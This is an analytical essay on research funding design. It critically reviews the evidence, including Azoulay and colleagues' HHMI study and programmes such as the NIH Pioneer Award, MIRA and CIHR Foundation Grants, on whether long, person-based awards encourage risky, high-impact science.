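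Suppose, in the earlier example, that half of a funder's scientists explore and the other half do nothing and always fail. After one period, 61% of those who have failed are idle. If the funder keeps supporting everyone and the unsuccessful explorers return to the known method, then after five periods 96% of those who have failed every time are idle. The funder can now tell the two groups apart fairly well, but it has paid the idle ones for five periods. If only 5% of the scientists were idle, they would make up less than 8% of the first-period failures, and forgiving those failures would cost little. Tolerance is therefore cheaper for a funder that selects people with a long record of hard work, and a policy that suits HHMI might be wasteful if the NIH applied it to every applicant.

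A funder can also learn more about what scientists are doing. Gross and Bergstrom note that close colleagues can see how hard a scientist works, even though the wider scientific community can't. Manso finds that a funder with even a rough indication of what someone is doing should base part of the reward on it. Regular contact with a laboratory might therefore reduce the conflict between effort and risk, although the scientist would have to accept more supervision.

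### Stopping weak projects early

The blog Nintil describes a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015) that supports less tolerance for early failure. In the model, a funder gets the most breakthroughs by supporting many projects and stopping those that show no early promise. Nintil objects that the model treats the pool of projects as fixed, whereas researchers decide what to propose partly by what they expect funders to support. Researchers who expect early cuts may never propose slow projects. Azoulay and Greenblatt likewise suggest that scientists may withhold bold ideas from funders they expect to penalise such ideas.

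The two policies conflict less if the funder can stop a project without dropping the scientist. Suppose a funder supports ten scientists in the two-period example. If all ten explore and those who fail return to the known method, the funder can expect 10.25 successes. It could expect the same number if it dismissed everyone who failed and hired replacements to use the known method, provided the original ten still explored. But under that policy each of them would do better to use the known method from the start, and the expected total would fall to 10. The funder should therefore end failed projects early, as Vilkkumaa and colleagues recommend, but keep funding the scientists who ran them. This works less well if a scientist's skills are useful only for the failed project, or if the scientist is too attached to it to give it up.

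### Judging before or after the experiment

In Manso's model, the scientist and funder agree on the new method's chances of success. But a scientist may have good reasons for confidence that reviewers don't share, as Capecchi did. In *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, Gross and Bergstrom (2021) model this kind of disagreement. They assume that scientists value findings that change what people believe, and compare reviewing proposals with reviewing completed work.

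Suppose a scientist thinks a surprising hypothesis has an 80% chance of being true, while reviewers give it 5%. When they read the proposal, the reviewers see little value in the experiment because they expect it to confirm what they already think. The scientist expects the result to surprise them. Review after the experiment rewards the scientist for being right when others are wrong, while review beforehand gives little credit for the scientist's own confidence. Most researchers must pass both kinds of review, first to win a grant and then to publish, and the two can favour different questions.

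This result seems to contradict Gross and Bergstrom's later finding that rewarding results makes scientists cautious, but the two models leave out different things. The 2021 model is about beliefs and leaves out the risk a failed project poses to a scientist's livelihood. The 2024 model includes that risk, but its scientists are all alike and it leaves out proposal review. A scientist with an unpopular idea may well prefer a funder who waits for results, as long as the money lasts until the results arrive.

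## The comparison of HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists

If Manso's model is right, HHMI investigators should explore more than NIH-funded scientists. But HHMI selects investigators for their talent, so they would probably do excellent work under any funding terms. Azoulay and colleagues therefore needed to compare them with equally able scientists funded by the NIH. Runners-up in HHMI's own competitions would have been the natural comparison group, but the researchers could not identify them. HHMI's panels also gave nominees letter grades instead of numerical scores, so the researchers could not compare nominees just above and just below a cut-off.

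### Who was in the study

The study follows 73 of HHMI's 1993–1995 appointees up to 2006, leaving out three others who withdrew from the programme voluntarily. The controls are 393 scientists who had won a Pew, Searle, Beckman, Packard or Rita Allen scholarship, which are prestigious prizes for biologists just setting up their own laboratories. A Pew scholarship paid $60,000 a year for four years, and the prizes in general came to about 35% of a typical R01, so the winners still had to compete for NIH grants.

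In both cases a jury of senior scientists chose people for their record and promise, without judging a particular project. But the prize juries chose scientists at the start of their independent careers, when it is hard to separate their work from their supervisor's. HHMI typically chose people who were about to come up for tenure, so its jury had several more years of evidence to go on.

MIT News reported in 2009 that an early version of the study also compared HHMI investigators with a second control group, 92 holders of the NIH's MERIT award, which supports highly promising projects. The HHMI investigators had published about as many papers in the top 5% by citations as the MERIT holders, and 50% more in the top 1%. These figures are probably based on raw career averages, because the corresponding figures for the prize winners are close to the raw ones. The revision of January 2011 gives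 results only for the prize winners, though a sample of 165, the total of the 73 HHMI investigators and 92 MERIT holders, still appears in an appendix. Azoulay and colleagues also mention only one control group in the abstract of the final version, published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* later that year.

Adjusted results for the MERIT group would be useful, since its members seem to have been closer to HHMI investigators in accomplishment, but the results would still be hard to interpret. José Luis Ricón, of the blog Nintil, lists MERIT among the NIH awards that resemble HHMI's, and if the terms were similar, the theory would also predict a smaller gap.

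### Making the groups comparable

HHMI investigators were ahead of the prize winners before HHMI appointed them. The table gives averages per scientist. The "after" figures are career totals minus the totals at appointment.

| Papers per scientist | HHMI, before | HHMI, after | Prize winners, before | Prize winners, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 32.7 | 62.9 | 24.8 | 40.2 |
| Top 5% by citations | 16.9 | 28.7 | 9.6 | 12.6 |
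| Top 1% by citations | 8.5 | 12.5 | 3.7 | 4.2 |

Azoulay and colleagues rank each paper against other life science papers from the same year, because older papers have had longer to collect citations. A paper from 1980 needed 98 citations to reach the top 5%, while one from 2000 needed 57. The researchers leave out review articles, which attract many citations without being especially original.

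They then adjust for the head start in two ways. The first is to give more weight to the controls who most resembled HHMI investigators. They estimate each scientist's chance of appointment from such things as highly cited papers as head of a laboratory, NIH funding, sex, type of laboratory and career age. To measure the award's effect on the kind of person who gets it, they give a control with an estimated chance *p* a weight of

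*p* / (1 − *p*)

A control with a 50% chance of appointment counts as one person, while a control with a 5% chance counts as about a twentieth of a person. Weighting can't help when somebody has no counterpart, so the comparison excludes four HHMI investigators whose records were better than any control's. It also excludes 45 controls who had almost no chance of appointment, mostly because they had not published an influential paper since setting up their laboratories. This leaves 69 HHMI investigators and 348 controls.

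The second adjustment, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group's output changed instead of how much each group produced. HHMI investigators published 1.92 times as many papers after appointment as before, and the prize winners published 1.62 times as many over the same years. The ratio of these two figures is 1.19, so HHMI investigators' output grew by a factor 19% larger. This method removes the effect of any advantage that stays constant over a career, such as intelligence or conscientiousness. It assumes that both groups' output would have grown at the same rate if HHMI had appointed nobody.

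The economists doubted that assumption because HHMI investigators had been unusually productive in the years just before appointment. They therefore preferred to combine the two adjustments, first reweighting the controls and then comparing changes.

### More hits

The next table converts the study's main estimates into percentages. Each is the extra output of HHMI investigators relative to the controls.

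| Type of paper | Simple comparison | Reweighted controls | Difference-in-differences | Both (preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 52% | 25% | 19% | 39% |
| Top 25% by citations | 67% | 36% | 24% | 31% |
| Top 5% | 108% | 67% | 34% | 55% |
| Top 1% | 162% | 126% | 44% | 97% |

The famous figure is 97%, although the study's introduction gives it as 96%. *We Need a New Science of Progress*, an essay Ricón quotes, claims that HHMI's grants made scientists 96% "more likely to produce breakthrough work". This is a loose reading, because the study estimated how many more top-1% papers they published. Such papers are fairly common among scientists of this standing, making up about 22% of the HHMI group's career output and 12% of the prize winners'.

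The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on so few scientists. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 215%. For the plain difference-in-differences estimate of 44%, the interval is 8% to 92%. Every method shows more top papers in the HHMI group and a larger gap at the very top than for papers in general, but the size of the gap varies a good deal between methods.

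For three years after appointment, the HHMI investigators and the reweighted controls published at about the same rate, and the controls may even have been slightly ahead in top-5% papers. The HHMI group pulled ahead only after four or five years, as one would expect if scientists had spent the first years learning new methods. In interviews, eight current and former investigators recognised this idea of "retooling". Some started new projects at once, for instance by moving from yeast to mice or from Huntington's disease to autism. Others waited until HHMI had renewed their appointments before branching out, which suggests that they didn't entirely trust its promise to tolerate early failure.

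The slow start may also explain part of why the methods give different estimates. The preferred estimate compares 1986–1994 with 1998–2006, which leaves out most of the years in which the groups hardly differed. The plain difference-in-differences estimate includes those years, which would tend to make it smaller.

### More flops, and some new topics

If HHMI investigators were taking more risks, they should also have had more failures. Azoulay and colleagues count a paper as a flop if it ranks lower by citations than anything the same scientist had published before appointment. They give the example of Iva Greenwald of Columbia University, whom HHMI appointed in 1994. Her least cited earlier paper was at the 52nd percentile. She later published three hits in the top percentile and three flops. The flops were at the 32nd, 44th and 50th percentiles, so a flop can be a fairly ordinary paper.

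According to the introduction, HHMI investigators had 35% more flops than the prize winners, but the estimates in the results are 41% before reweighting and 31% or 37% afterwards, depending on whether the weights represent all the scientists or only those like the HHMI group. The economists regard the flops as some of their best evidence, because a panel that simply picked the most talented people should have ended up with fewer flops.

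However, someone who publishes more papers will have more flops even without taking greater risks. In the same two reweighted comparisons, HHMI investigators published about 25% more papers overall. They therefore had only about 4% to 9% more flops per paper, a difference far too small to detect in a sample of this size. Without adjustment, the two groups had almost the same average number of flops (3.48 and 3.45). The study also counts papers in the bottom quarter by citations, which usually means three citations or fewer. HHMI investigators had somewhat more of these, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference of zero.

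There is better evidence that HHMI investigators changed topics. Azoulay and colleagues measured the share of subject headings on scientists' later papers that had already appeared on their earlier ones. The share was 8.5% for HHMI investigators and 10.4% for the prize winners, and they estimated the difference due to appointment at about 10%. The HHMI group's larger output may account for some of this, since more papers have more headings. Journals from a slightly wider range of fields also cited the HHMI investigators' work.

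HHMI investigators' subject headings were newer too, but only slightly. Ricón reads the preferred estimate as 0.027 years, or about ten days, and calls the difference negligible. He may be misreading the units. If the coefficient is a proportional change, as in the study's citation estimates, the difference is 2.7% of an average age of about 23 years, or roughly seven months. That is still small, and the plain difference-in-differences estimate is not statistically significant.

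HHMI investigators could still apply to the NIH, and the study also looks at how they fared. Between 2003 and 2008 they averaged 3.2 R01 applications each, while the prize winners averaged 5.1. Study sections gave the HHMI investigators' applications worse scores, averaging 178 against 162 on a scale from 100 (best) to 500. Azoulay and colleagues see this as a sign that NIH panels discourage exploration, but they also mention that people with HHMI funding may put less effort into their proposals.

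These are raw averages. The adjusted results are confusing because the text describes HHMI investigators' scores as worse, but the coefficients in the accompanying table are negative, which on this scale would mean better scores. Either the economists reversed the scale for this calculation or there is a mistake in the table or the text. Until somebody clears this up, the NIH scores add little to the case.

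### What HHMI did at renewal

HHMI's terms could have encouraged exploration only if its reviewers were as lenient in practice as its policies suggested. HHMI dismissed 11 of 71 investigators (15.5%) at the first review and 17 of the remaining 60 (28.3%) at the second, so 43 passed both.

The low rate of dismissal could mean that the panel forgave poor results or that few investigators had any. Azoulay and colleagues therefore tested whether investigators with better results were more likely to be renewed. They found no sign of this at the first review. At the second, each additional paper from the preceding term raised the chance of renewal by about 2.4 percentage points, and each paper in the top 1% raised it by about 5.3 points. Although there were only eleven dismissals, the estimates for the first review are precise enough to rule out effects this large. This pattern matches Manso's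 recommendation to tolerate early failure and reward later success.

The economists also conclude that HHMI's panels cared more about transformative work than about the length of a CV, because a top-1% paper counted for twice as much as an average one. Their own results make this doubtful, since the total number of papers predicted the second renewal considerably better than the number of top-1% papers did. Investigators differ much more in total papers than in top-1% papers, so the length of the CV may still have decided more cases. If so, HHMI investigators had more reason to keep publishing steadily than the programme's reputation suggests.

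The contrast with the NIH may also be weaker than the study suggests. The study gives three years as the length of a typical R01, but Ricón says that fewer than 10% run for three years or less and that such short grants were already uncommon by 2011. The study's figures on grant length pool R01s that began between the early 1970s and the early 2000s. If most R01s ran for four or five years, any effect of HHMI's terms must have come mainly from the gentler first review, the phase-down or the freedom to change direction.

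### Were the controls good enough?

Ricón accepts that HHMI investigators accomplished more than the controls, but he doubts that the award was the reason, because they already had 2.3 times as many top-1% papers before appointment. The most successful HHMI investigator eventually had 144 such papers, while the most successful prize winner had 38, even though there were more than five times as many prize winners. He thinks statistical adjustment can hardly make up for such a difference.

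Some of these problems are less damaging than they sound. The study's estimates exclude the four HHMI investigators with the most exceptional records, probably including the one with 144 papers. Because the study compares changes, it also removes any lead the HHMI investigators had that would have stayed the same. Ricón's table of career outcomes even shows HHMI investigators winning Nobel Prizes at 4.7 times the controls' rate, but each group had only one laureate.

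Ricón makes a more serious point about what the HHMI panel knew. He is right that the model estimating each scientist's chance of appointment misses most of what decided who was appointed. The model is a logit, which is used for yes-or-no outcomes, and it fits poorly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.16. Ricón describes it as a Poisson regression that explains 16% of the variance, but a pseudo-R² compares a model's fit with that of a model with no predictors, so it can't be read as a share of variance.

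The model's poor fit would not matter if HHMI had drawn lots among equally accomplished scientists. No model could have predicted the winners, and the comparison would have been excellent. But HHMI's panel chose by examining the shortlisted nominees' records and future plans in depth. To choose their variables, Azoulay and colleagues asked senior HHMI administrators what the panel looked for, and were told it wanted evidence of independence and of an ability to run a laboratory. The study could represent these only by counts of papers and NIH dollars, and the dollars did not predict appointment at all. It omits whatever else the panel learned from reading a nominee's papers and plans.

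Ricón uses an analogy to fund managers to explain why this could matter. If an investor picks the funds with the best returns over the past five years, some will have skilled managers and others will have been lucky, and the lucky ones will do worse afterwards. A group of controls with excellent records will also include some scientists who were lucky. If the HHMI panel could tell the skilled scientists from the lucky ones, its investigators would outperform the controls even if the award had no effect.

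Suppose half of the controls with outstanding records normally produce eight top papers in a decade, and the other half normally produce four but had a lucky decade with eight. Over the next decade, the group would average six. If HHMI chose only scientists of the first kind, its investigators would average eight, or 33% more, even if their funding had no effect. Giving more weight to the controls with the best records doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, because those scientists are the most likely to have been lucky. As Ricón points out, the reweighted controls did publish fewer top papers after the appointment date, and the study doesn't explain the decline.

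This is a reason to take the plain difference-in-differences estimate seriously. Ricón gives it as 43% for top-1% papers, though the coefficient converts to 44%. The economists say that the plain method is the one exposed to bias from existing trends, and that they reweighted the controls to deal with it. Ricón mistakenly writes that they admit their preferred method is more exposed, and he gives this as his reason for preferring the plain estimate. The HHMI group may also have had a lucky run just before appointment. Its output should then have fallen back afterwards, which would make the plain estimate too low. These data don't show which bias is larger.

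### Scientists who were about to explore anyway

Even if the two groups were perfectly matched on past success, they could still differ, because the HHMI panel may have been good at spotting scientists who were about to try something new. Comparing each scientist with their own past doesn't rule this out, since the change would have come at the same time as the award.

Azoulay and colleagues can't rule out that HHMI chose scientists who were already inclined to explore, but they think it unlikely for two reasons. Before appointment, the subject headings on the two groups' papers were about equally new, and a similarly wide range of journals cited their work. If HHMI had been choosing explorers, some of them should already have been exploring. The HHMI and prize juries also included the same sort of people, and sometimes the same individuals, so HHMI's reviewers were probably no better at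 spotting explorers than the prize juries were.

The second reason is weak. Equally skilled judges will choose better with more information, and the HHMI panel saw several years of independent work and a plan for the future. A nominee about to change direction would presumably have mentioned it in the plan. The first reason is better, although it doesn't account for someone who had so far been cautious and was waiting for the right moment.

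Adventurous scientists may also have sought out HHMI. Azoulay and colleagues reply that nobody could apply to the programme in those years, because universities nominated the candidates. Ricón answers that universities knew what HHMI liked and would have nominated creative people. In that case, HHMI's terms might still have mattered by giving those people the means to act on ideas they already had, but we shouldn't expect the same terms to make a cautious scientist bold.

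### Money, prestige and trainees

Even if appointment caused the extra papers, it could have done so by making scientists less afraid of failure, or simply by giving them more money, a famous title and better students. Azoulay and colleagues concede that attributing the increase to the incentives takes "an interpretive leap".

The alternative explanation that is hardest to dismiss is that HHMI investigators had more money. By the end of the study, they had received less from the NIH over their careers than the prize winners (an average of $4.3 million against $5.2 million), but they also had generous budgets from HHMI. The economists say that HHMI investigators did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. They cite a study by Jacob and Lefgren that found R01 money had little effect on citations, which would suggest that the extra funds didn't matter much. But they warn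 against applying that result here, because the study compared applicants who narrowly won or lost a grant, and the scientists in the HHMI comparison were far more accomplished.

They also argue that papers per dollar is a poor measure if truly creative ideas are scarce. A funder might pay twice as much for one important discovery as for two routine papers. This is fair, but someone then has to decide what a discovery is worth before the programme can be called efficient. The move to new topics is harder to attribute to money, because a larger budget could just as well pay for more of the same research. But starting work on a new organism or disease is expensive, and some scientists may have wanted to do it for years and been unable to afford it.

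The evidence on prestige is better. To test whether the title of HHMI investigator alone brings more citations, Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang looked at papers that investigators had published before their appointment. The award could not have improved those papers, so any later jump in their citations had to come from the title. They found only a very modest effect. Prestige can still help in ways this test doesn't measure, for example by getting new papers into better journals or attracting collaborators to the laboratory.

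The prestige of an HHMI appointment can also attract ambitious students and postdoctoral researchers. The 73 HHMI investigators trained 83 people who went on to win one of the early-career prizes, an average of 1.1 each, while the 393 controls trained 90, or 0.2 each. Azoulay and colleagues think it quite likely that talented young scientists with a taste for exploration chose HHMI laboratories. They don't explain how this fits with their conclusion that the incentives are the likely cause. If much of the new work came from the trainees' own ideas, HHMI's terms may have mattered mainly by drawing such people to a few laboratories. A funder who offered the same terms without the prestige might then get much less new work.

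The delay of four or five years doesn't settle the question either. Risky new work could explain it, but so could recruitment, because recruits need several years to arrive, learn and publish.

The study's estimates are probably too low, because 59 of the 73 HHMI investigators had written papers with at least one of the controls. If working with an HHMI investigator improved the controls' records, these collaborations would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

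Two studies of companies that Azoulay and colleagues cite give some support to the incentive explanation. Lerner and Wulf found that when companies deferred more of their research heads' pay, the companies' patents were cited more, while short-term incentives made no difference. Tian and Wang found that start-ups were more innovative when their investors were more tolerant of failure. Neither study involved a title like HHMI's. But neither assigned pay or investors at random, and investors who tolerate failure may also be better at choosing companies.

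There is a fairly strong case that HHMI investigators published more highly cited work than similar scientists, and a reasonable case that appointment was part of the cause. The case that tolerance for failure was responsible, rather than other features of the appointment, is weaker. The study had more than 400 citations when Ricón reviewed it, but he found no attempt to challenge it, which he thought worrying for such a large claim.

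### Whether other funders could copy HHMI

Azoulay told MIT News in 2009 that the study did not imply "that the NIH should transform itself into a version of the HHMI". He added that nobody knew what mix of exploration and exploitation science needs. Much of the public benefit of a discovery comes from later refinements, and shorter, more narrowly defined grants may suit that work well. He hoped eventually to bring randomised trials to science policy.

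In the study's final section, Azoulay and colleagues are similarly cautious about expanding HHMI's approach. They note that HHMI considers only exceptionally promising scientists, and that more typical ones might respond differently. HHMI's feedback also takes a great deal of eminent reviewers' time. A programme many times larger would have to accept less of their time or use less distinguished reviewers, and the advice might get worse.

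The NIH also has to satisfy Congress. It is under pressure to spread money across many institutions, including less famous ones. A private foundation can ignore that pressure. Funding projects makes the choice look less personal, so it may be easier to defend to politicians than giving a few scientists millions of dollars to spend as they like.

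## Evidence from other long or person-based awards

Despite these constraints, the NIH has run some person-based awards since 2004. Other institutions offer scientists only some of HHMI's terms. Canada gave selected scientists seven-year grants, Japanese universities give professors research money without a competition, and tenure gives academics a secure job but no new research money. Nobody assigned these terms at random, so some of any difference in results may come from the kind of scientist who received them.

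### Five years to follow an idea

The NIH Director's Pioneer Award paid $500,000 a year in direct costs for five years to scientists with unusually ambitious ideas. Applicants wrote a short essay instead of a detailed research plan, and finalists came to the NIH for an interview. Winners had plenty of money, some prestige and, like HHMI investigators, the freedom to change direction, but they could not renew the award. In Manso's terms, the NIH tolerated early failure but did not reward late success, except perhaps through a better chance of winning other grants.

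*An Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Director's Pioneer Award* (Lal, Wilson and colleagues, 2012) studied the 35 scientists who won the award between 2004 and 2006. It compared them with finalists who had missed out, similar R01 holders and HHMI investigators, and had 94 experts rate the research. The experts thought the Pioneers' work had more impact than the R01 holders'. However, when the evaluators put together portfolios of R01 grants that cost as much as the Pioneer awards, most of the portfolios had more citations in total than the Pioneer awards did.

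The two results are compatible. The average R01 provided $225,000 a year in 2007, so one Pioneer award cost about as much as 2.2 R01s of the same length. Those R01s supported more laboratories, which presumably published more papers. A funder who wants as many citations as possible should probably choose the R01s, while one who would pay extra for a few important results might choose the Pioneers. But the second funder would be relying on the judgement of experts, who often know whose work they are rating.

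The finalists are the best comparison group for separating the award's effect from the effect of selection, because they had passed the same early screening. But the interview was meant to pick the most promising of them, so the winners may have been better to begin with. The R01 holders are a weaker comparison, since matching them on their records can't show whether they had equally bold ideas that needed funding. A gap in either direction between the Pioneers and the HHMI investigators would be hard to interpret, because the HHMI investigators were established scientists whose funding could be renewed.

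Lal and colleagues also interviewed the Pioneers. About a third had changed their plans, and about a third judged their project a failure. Their answers are more direct evidence of risk than the HHMI study's count of poorly cited papers, because they include failures that never led to a paper. With only 35 scientists, though, the underlying failure rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 50%. These figures would mean more alongside R01 holders' answers to the same questions, since R01 holders also change course and have projects fail. Scientists may also find it easier to admit failure when their funder has told them to take risks.

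### A renewal that most people pass

The National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), which funds basic biology, runs a larger NIH experiment called the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA). It supports a laboratory's research as a whole, generally for five years, and replaces the separate grants a scientist would otherwise hold from the institute. According to NIGMS's *Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA) (R35)*, the award is meant to improve the chances of important breakthroughs by giving scientists more stability and flexibility, and to spread money more widely. Like HHMI's funding, MIRA is renewable and lets scientists change direction, but it carries much less prestige and money.

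The first MIRA grants, awarded in 2016, came up for renewal in 2021. The institute renewed 86% of them, compared with 45.3% of R01s, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biological societies. HHMI kept almost the same share of its investigators, 84.5%, at its first review in the 1990s.

The difference in renewal rates has a large effect on how long a scientist can expect funding to last. A scientist with five-year awards would receive about 36 years of support on average if the chance of renewal were always 86%, and about nine years if it were always 45.3%. This comparison exaggerates the difference in security, because a scientist who fails to renew an R01 can apply again and may have another grant in the meantime.

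The people also differed. NIGMS's *Application, Review, Funding, and Demographic Trends for Maximizing Investigators' Research Awards (MIRA)* (2019) reports that in the first two rounds, established scientists could apply only if they had at least two R01-equivalent awards, or one large one, from the institute. They had already shown that they could win NIH competitions, so many of them would probably have renewed their R01s too.

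We also can't tell from a high renewal rate whether reviewers forgave failures or scientists avoided risks. The NIH could check whether better results made renewal more likely, as Azoulay and colleagues did for HHMI. It could also study R01 holders who applied to convert their grants to MIRAs. NIGMS's *MIRA Renewals* (2022) covers this group's award rates. Because NIH panels give numerical scores, researchers could compare applicants just above and just below the funding cut-off, which they couldn't do for HHMI.

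### Choosing people fairly

Canada's Foundation Grants were closer in length to HHMI appointments. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), the national funder of health research, created them for scientists who had done very well in its ordinary competitions. CIHR wanted to give these scientists the flexibility to pursue new lines of inquiry, according to its *Message from the President* (2019). In the final competition, it made 28 awards averaging C$2.9 million over seven years (CIHR, *Foundation Grant*), or about C$415,000 a year.

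CIHR announced in April 2019 that it would end the Foundation Grant programme, partly because women did worse than men at the first stage of the competition, where reviewers mainly assessed the applicant. CIHR invited additional women to the second stage in the last round but was unwilling to keep correcting the results this way, according to *Key considerations for sunsetting the Foundation Grant program*. In CIHR's project grant competition, women won grants roughly in proportion to their share of applications.

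In *Are gender gaps due to evaluations of the applicant or the science?*, Witteman and colleagues (2019) found that, after adjusting for age and field of research, women's success rate was 4.0 percentage points below men's when reviewers focused on the scientist, but only 0.9 points below when they focused on the proposed research. Person-based awards may free scientists from defending a project in detail, but they also give more weight to reputation, which reviewers may judge unfairly.

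The end of the programme is weak evidence about whether long awards encourage exploration. The first competition opened in 2014, so none of the seven-year grants had finished when CIHR decided to end the programme. CIHR's *Operating Support Program Evaluation* also reports that the agency introduced wider reforms while money was tight, had problems carrying them out, and received mixed reactions from researchers. A comparison of Foundation Grant holders with other Canadian scientists would also have to account for CIHR's deliberate choice of people who were already highly successful.

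CIHR's decision might also make scientists more wary of funders' promises. Anyone who started a slow project in the hope of winning a second Foundation Grant had to find another source of money. HHMI has kept its programme going for decades, which probably makes its promises easier to believe.

### Money without a competition

Professors in Japan receive block funding, which their universities provide regardless of past performance, and can also compete for project grants. Block funding offers the freedom of an HHMI appointment without its prestige, generous budget or demanding selection. In *Funding model and creativity in science* (2018), Wang, Lee and Walsh therefore tested the hypothesis that competitively funded projects would lead to less novel papers than block-funded ones. They surveyed Japanese scientists about individual projects and measured the novelty of the resulting papers.

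They found the opposite on average. But among assistant professors, women and scientists outside the seven leading universities, projects with block funding were relatively more novel. Competitive funding was therefore associated with more novelty for scientists of high standing and less for those of low standing. The abstract emphasises the results for junior and female researchers.

Wang and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Reviewers may accept an unorthodox idea from a famous professor but reject it from an unknown one, which would be a selection effect. Or winning a grant may constrain junior scientists more than senior ones, which would be a treatment effect. They cite Goldfarb's argument that able researchers have several possible funders, so they can divert effort from what any one funder wants, while others have to stay closer to the agency's goals. Capecchi was in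 the stronger position because he had two other projects the NIH liked.

We can't tell from the study how much each effect contributes, because it covers projects at only one point in time. Professors with access to both kinds of money also choose which projects to submit to a competition. They might seek a competitive grant for their most original idea because it needs an expensive instrument, and pay for routine work from the block grant. Competitively funded projects would then look more novel even if competition did nothing to encourage novelty.

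The study also measures novelty rather than risk. Evidence on efficiency doesn't clearly favour either system. Auranen and Nieminen (2010), whom Wang and colleagues cite, compared countries and found no clear relationship between how competitive their funding was and how efficiently their universities produced research.

### Security without new money

Tenure protects an academic's job but brings no research budget, so it shows how job security affects research without extra money. If fear of losing their jobs makes scientists cautious, they should explore more after getting tenure. *Academic tenure, risk-taking and the diversification of scientific research* (Franzoni and Rossi-Lamastra, 2017) found that tenured scientists' work was more novel and diverged more from other research. Tripodi and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a study of more than 12,000 American academics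 in 15 disciplines.

Tripodi and colleagues measured novelty by looking for unusual combinations of earlier work. Novelty rose over a career, and the most novel papers tended to come after tenure, according to Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work*. Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* reports that about two-thirds of professors began research on at least one new topic within five years of getting tenure.

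However, in all 15 disciplines, professors published more papers in the top 5% by citations before tenure than after. The study compared papers from the same year and subfield, so the drop wasn't simply due to recent papers having had less time to collect citations. Professors also typically published their most cited paper before tenure, even after controlling for age. HHMI investigators also moved to new topics, but they published more highly cited papers after appointment, so tenure and HHMI appointment seem to have had different results.

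One explanation is luck, the same problem Ricón raised about the HHMI study's controls. Universities give tenure to people who have just done well, and some of that success may be luck. Comparing people of the same career age who got tenure in different years removes the effect of ageing but not of luck, because a lucky run may bring tenure sooner.

Another explanation is that tenure weakens the reward for success as well as the punishment for failure. In this way it resembles the fixed wage in Ederer and Manso's experiment, whereas HHMI's stricter second review gave investigators a reason to turn their exploration into results. Citation counts may also undervalue some post-tenure work, since novel papers are slow to attract citations.

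Tenure doesn't protect a laboratory that needs grants to pay its staff. Publication rates rise steeply and peak just before tenure. Afterwards they stay near the peak in 10 of the 15 disciplines, including physics, and fall in the others, which include mathematics and sociology. Tripodi told Physics World that "collaborative teams and sustained funding streams may help maintain high productivity" in laboratory fields. Grant renewals may have the same effect by keeping up the pressure to publish. If so, studying tenure is a good way to learn how security affects mathematicians but not biologists, who still have to satisfy a study section every few years.

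### Whether scientists want more time

Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham tested grant length more directly in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), though with hypothetical grants. They asked a nationally representative sample of academic researchers how grants of randomly chosen amounts and durations would affect their research strategies. Because the terms were random, differences in the answers can't come from better scientists receiving better grants.

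Longer grants made respondents slightly more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. An assistant professor who must show results to a tenure committee in three years can't safely start a six-year project, even if the grant would pay for it. Both longer and larger grants also made respondents slightly less concerned with working quickly, which suggests that scientists hurry partly because they are competing for funding.

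Myers and Tham also estimated that researchers would give up very little money for a longer grant. One reason may be that money buys staff and equipment immediately, while extra years help only researchers who expect trouble getting another grant. Spreading the same amount over more years also leaves less for each year, so a laboratory that needs $300,000 a year to keep its staff would gain little from having $900,000 last six years instead of three.

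Myers and Tham conclude that grant terms probably matter more for who applies than for what the winners do. This counts against the view that HHMI's long terms caused its investigators' success. But Myers and Tham asked scientists about a single extra grant they had not yet received, and scientists may not foresee how they would behave after years of secure funding. Their answers could easily miss the delayed changes that some HHMI investigators described.

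The results also appear to conflict with those from Japan, where block funding was associated with relatively more novelty among junior scientists. This may be because block funding lets junior scientists avoid the review panel altogether, whereas a longer project grant only delays the next review. A funder that wants bolder work from junior scientists may therefore need not only to offer longer awards but also to change how it selects projects or persuade universities to change how they grant tenure.

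### Few large awards or many small ones

Long, generous awards leave a funder with money for fewer scientists. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) compared Canadian university researchers' funding with their impact, measured by their numbers of papers, citations and highly cited papers, and by citations to their most cited paper. Researchers with more money generally had more impact, but the gains shrank as grants grew, so those with large grants had less impact per dollar. Researchers whose funding increased did not predictably have more impact afterwards.

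In *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2020) reviewed 92 papers and also found that most of the arguments favoured spreading money more widely. Many of the empirical studies they covered found that returns stagnated or diminished as grants grew.

Smaller awards would still be a mistake if the additional scientists were much less productive. Suppose doubling a laboratory's budget raises its output by 50%. Halving a large award would then reduce the first scientist's output to two-thirds of its original level. Giving the other half to a second scientist would make up the loss if that person were at least half as productive as the first on the same budget. If they were equally productive, total output would rise by a third.

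There is some evidence that the next scientists in line are less productive. Park and colleagues (2015) studied an unexpected increase in the NIH's budget in 2009, which allowed it to fund projects it would otherwise have turned down. The projects chosen under the regular budget led to more papers than the extra projects, and those papers had more citations. But the extra projects would have to be much worse to cancel out the diminishing returns in the example.

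This evidence is mostly about papers and citations, so it could undervalue a rare discovery that needed a large laboratory. Fortin and Currie partly address this by looking at each researcher's most cited paper, but that doesn't account for discoveries that take longer to be recognised. Some research also has a minimum cost, such as the price of a microscope, so splitting awards would probably work better for theoretical research than for building a telescope like IceCube.

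The size and length of an award are also separate choices, so a funder could give many scientists modest budgets for eight years, which would provide security without concentrating money. Japanese block funding comes closest to this among the programmes here. HHMI and the Pioneer Award combined freedom with large budgets, so the evidence against large awards is not evidence against longer or freer ones.

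### A randomised trial of award length

A trial would start with applicants who had already passed peer review and then draw lots to decide which terms each received. This would remove the selection effect that complicates the HHMI study. The funder would also have to keep the amount of money separate from the length. It could do this with three groups:

- $300,000 a year for four years, or $1.2 million in total
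- $300,000 a year for eight years, or $2.4 million in total
- $600,000 a year for four years, also $2.4 million in total

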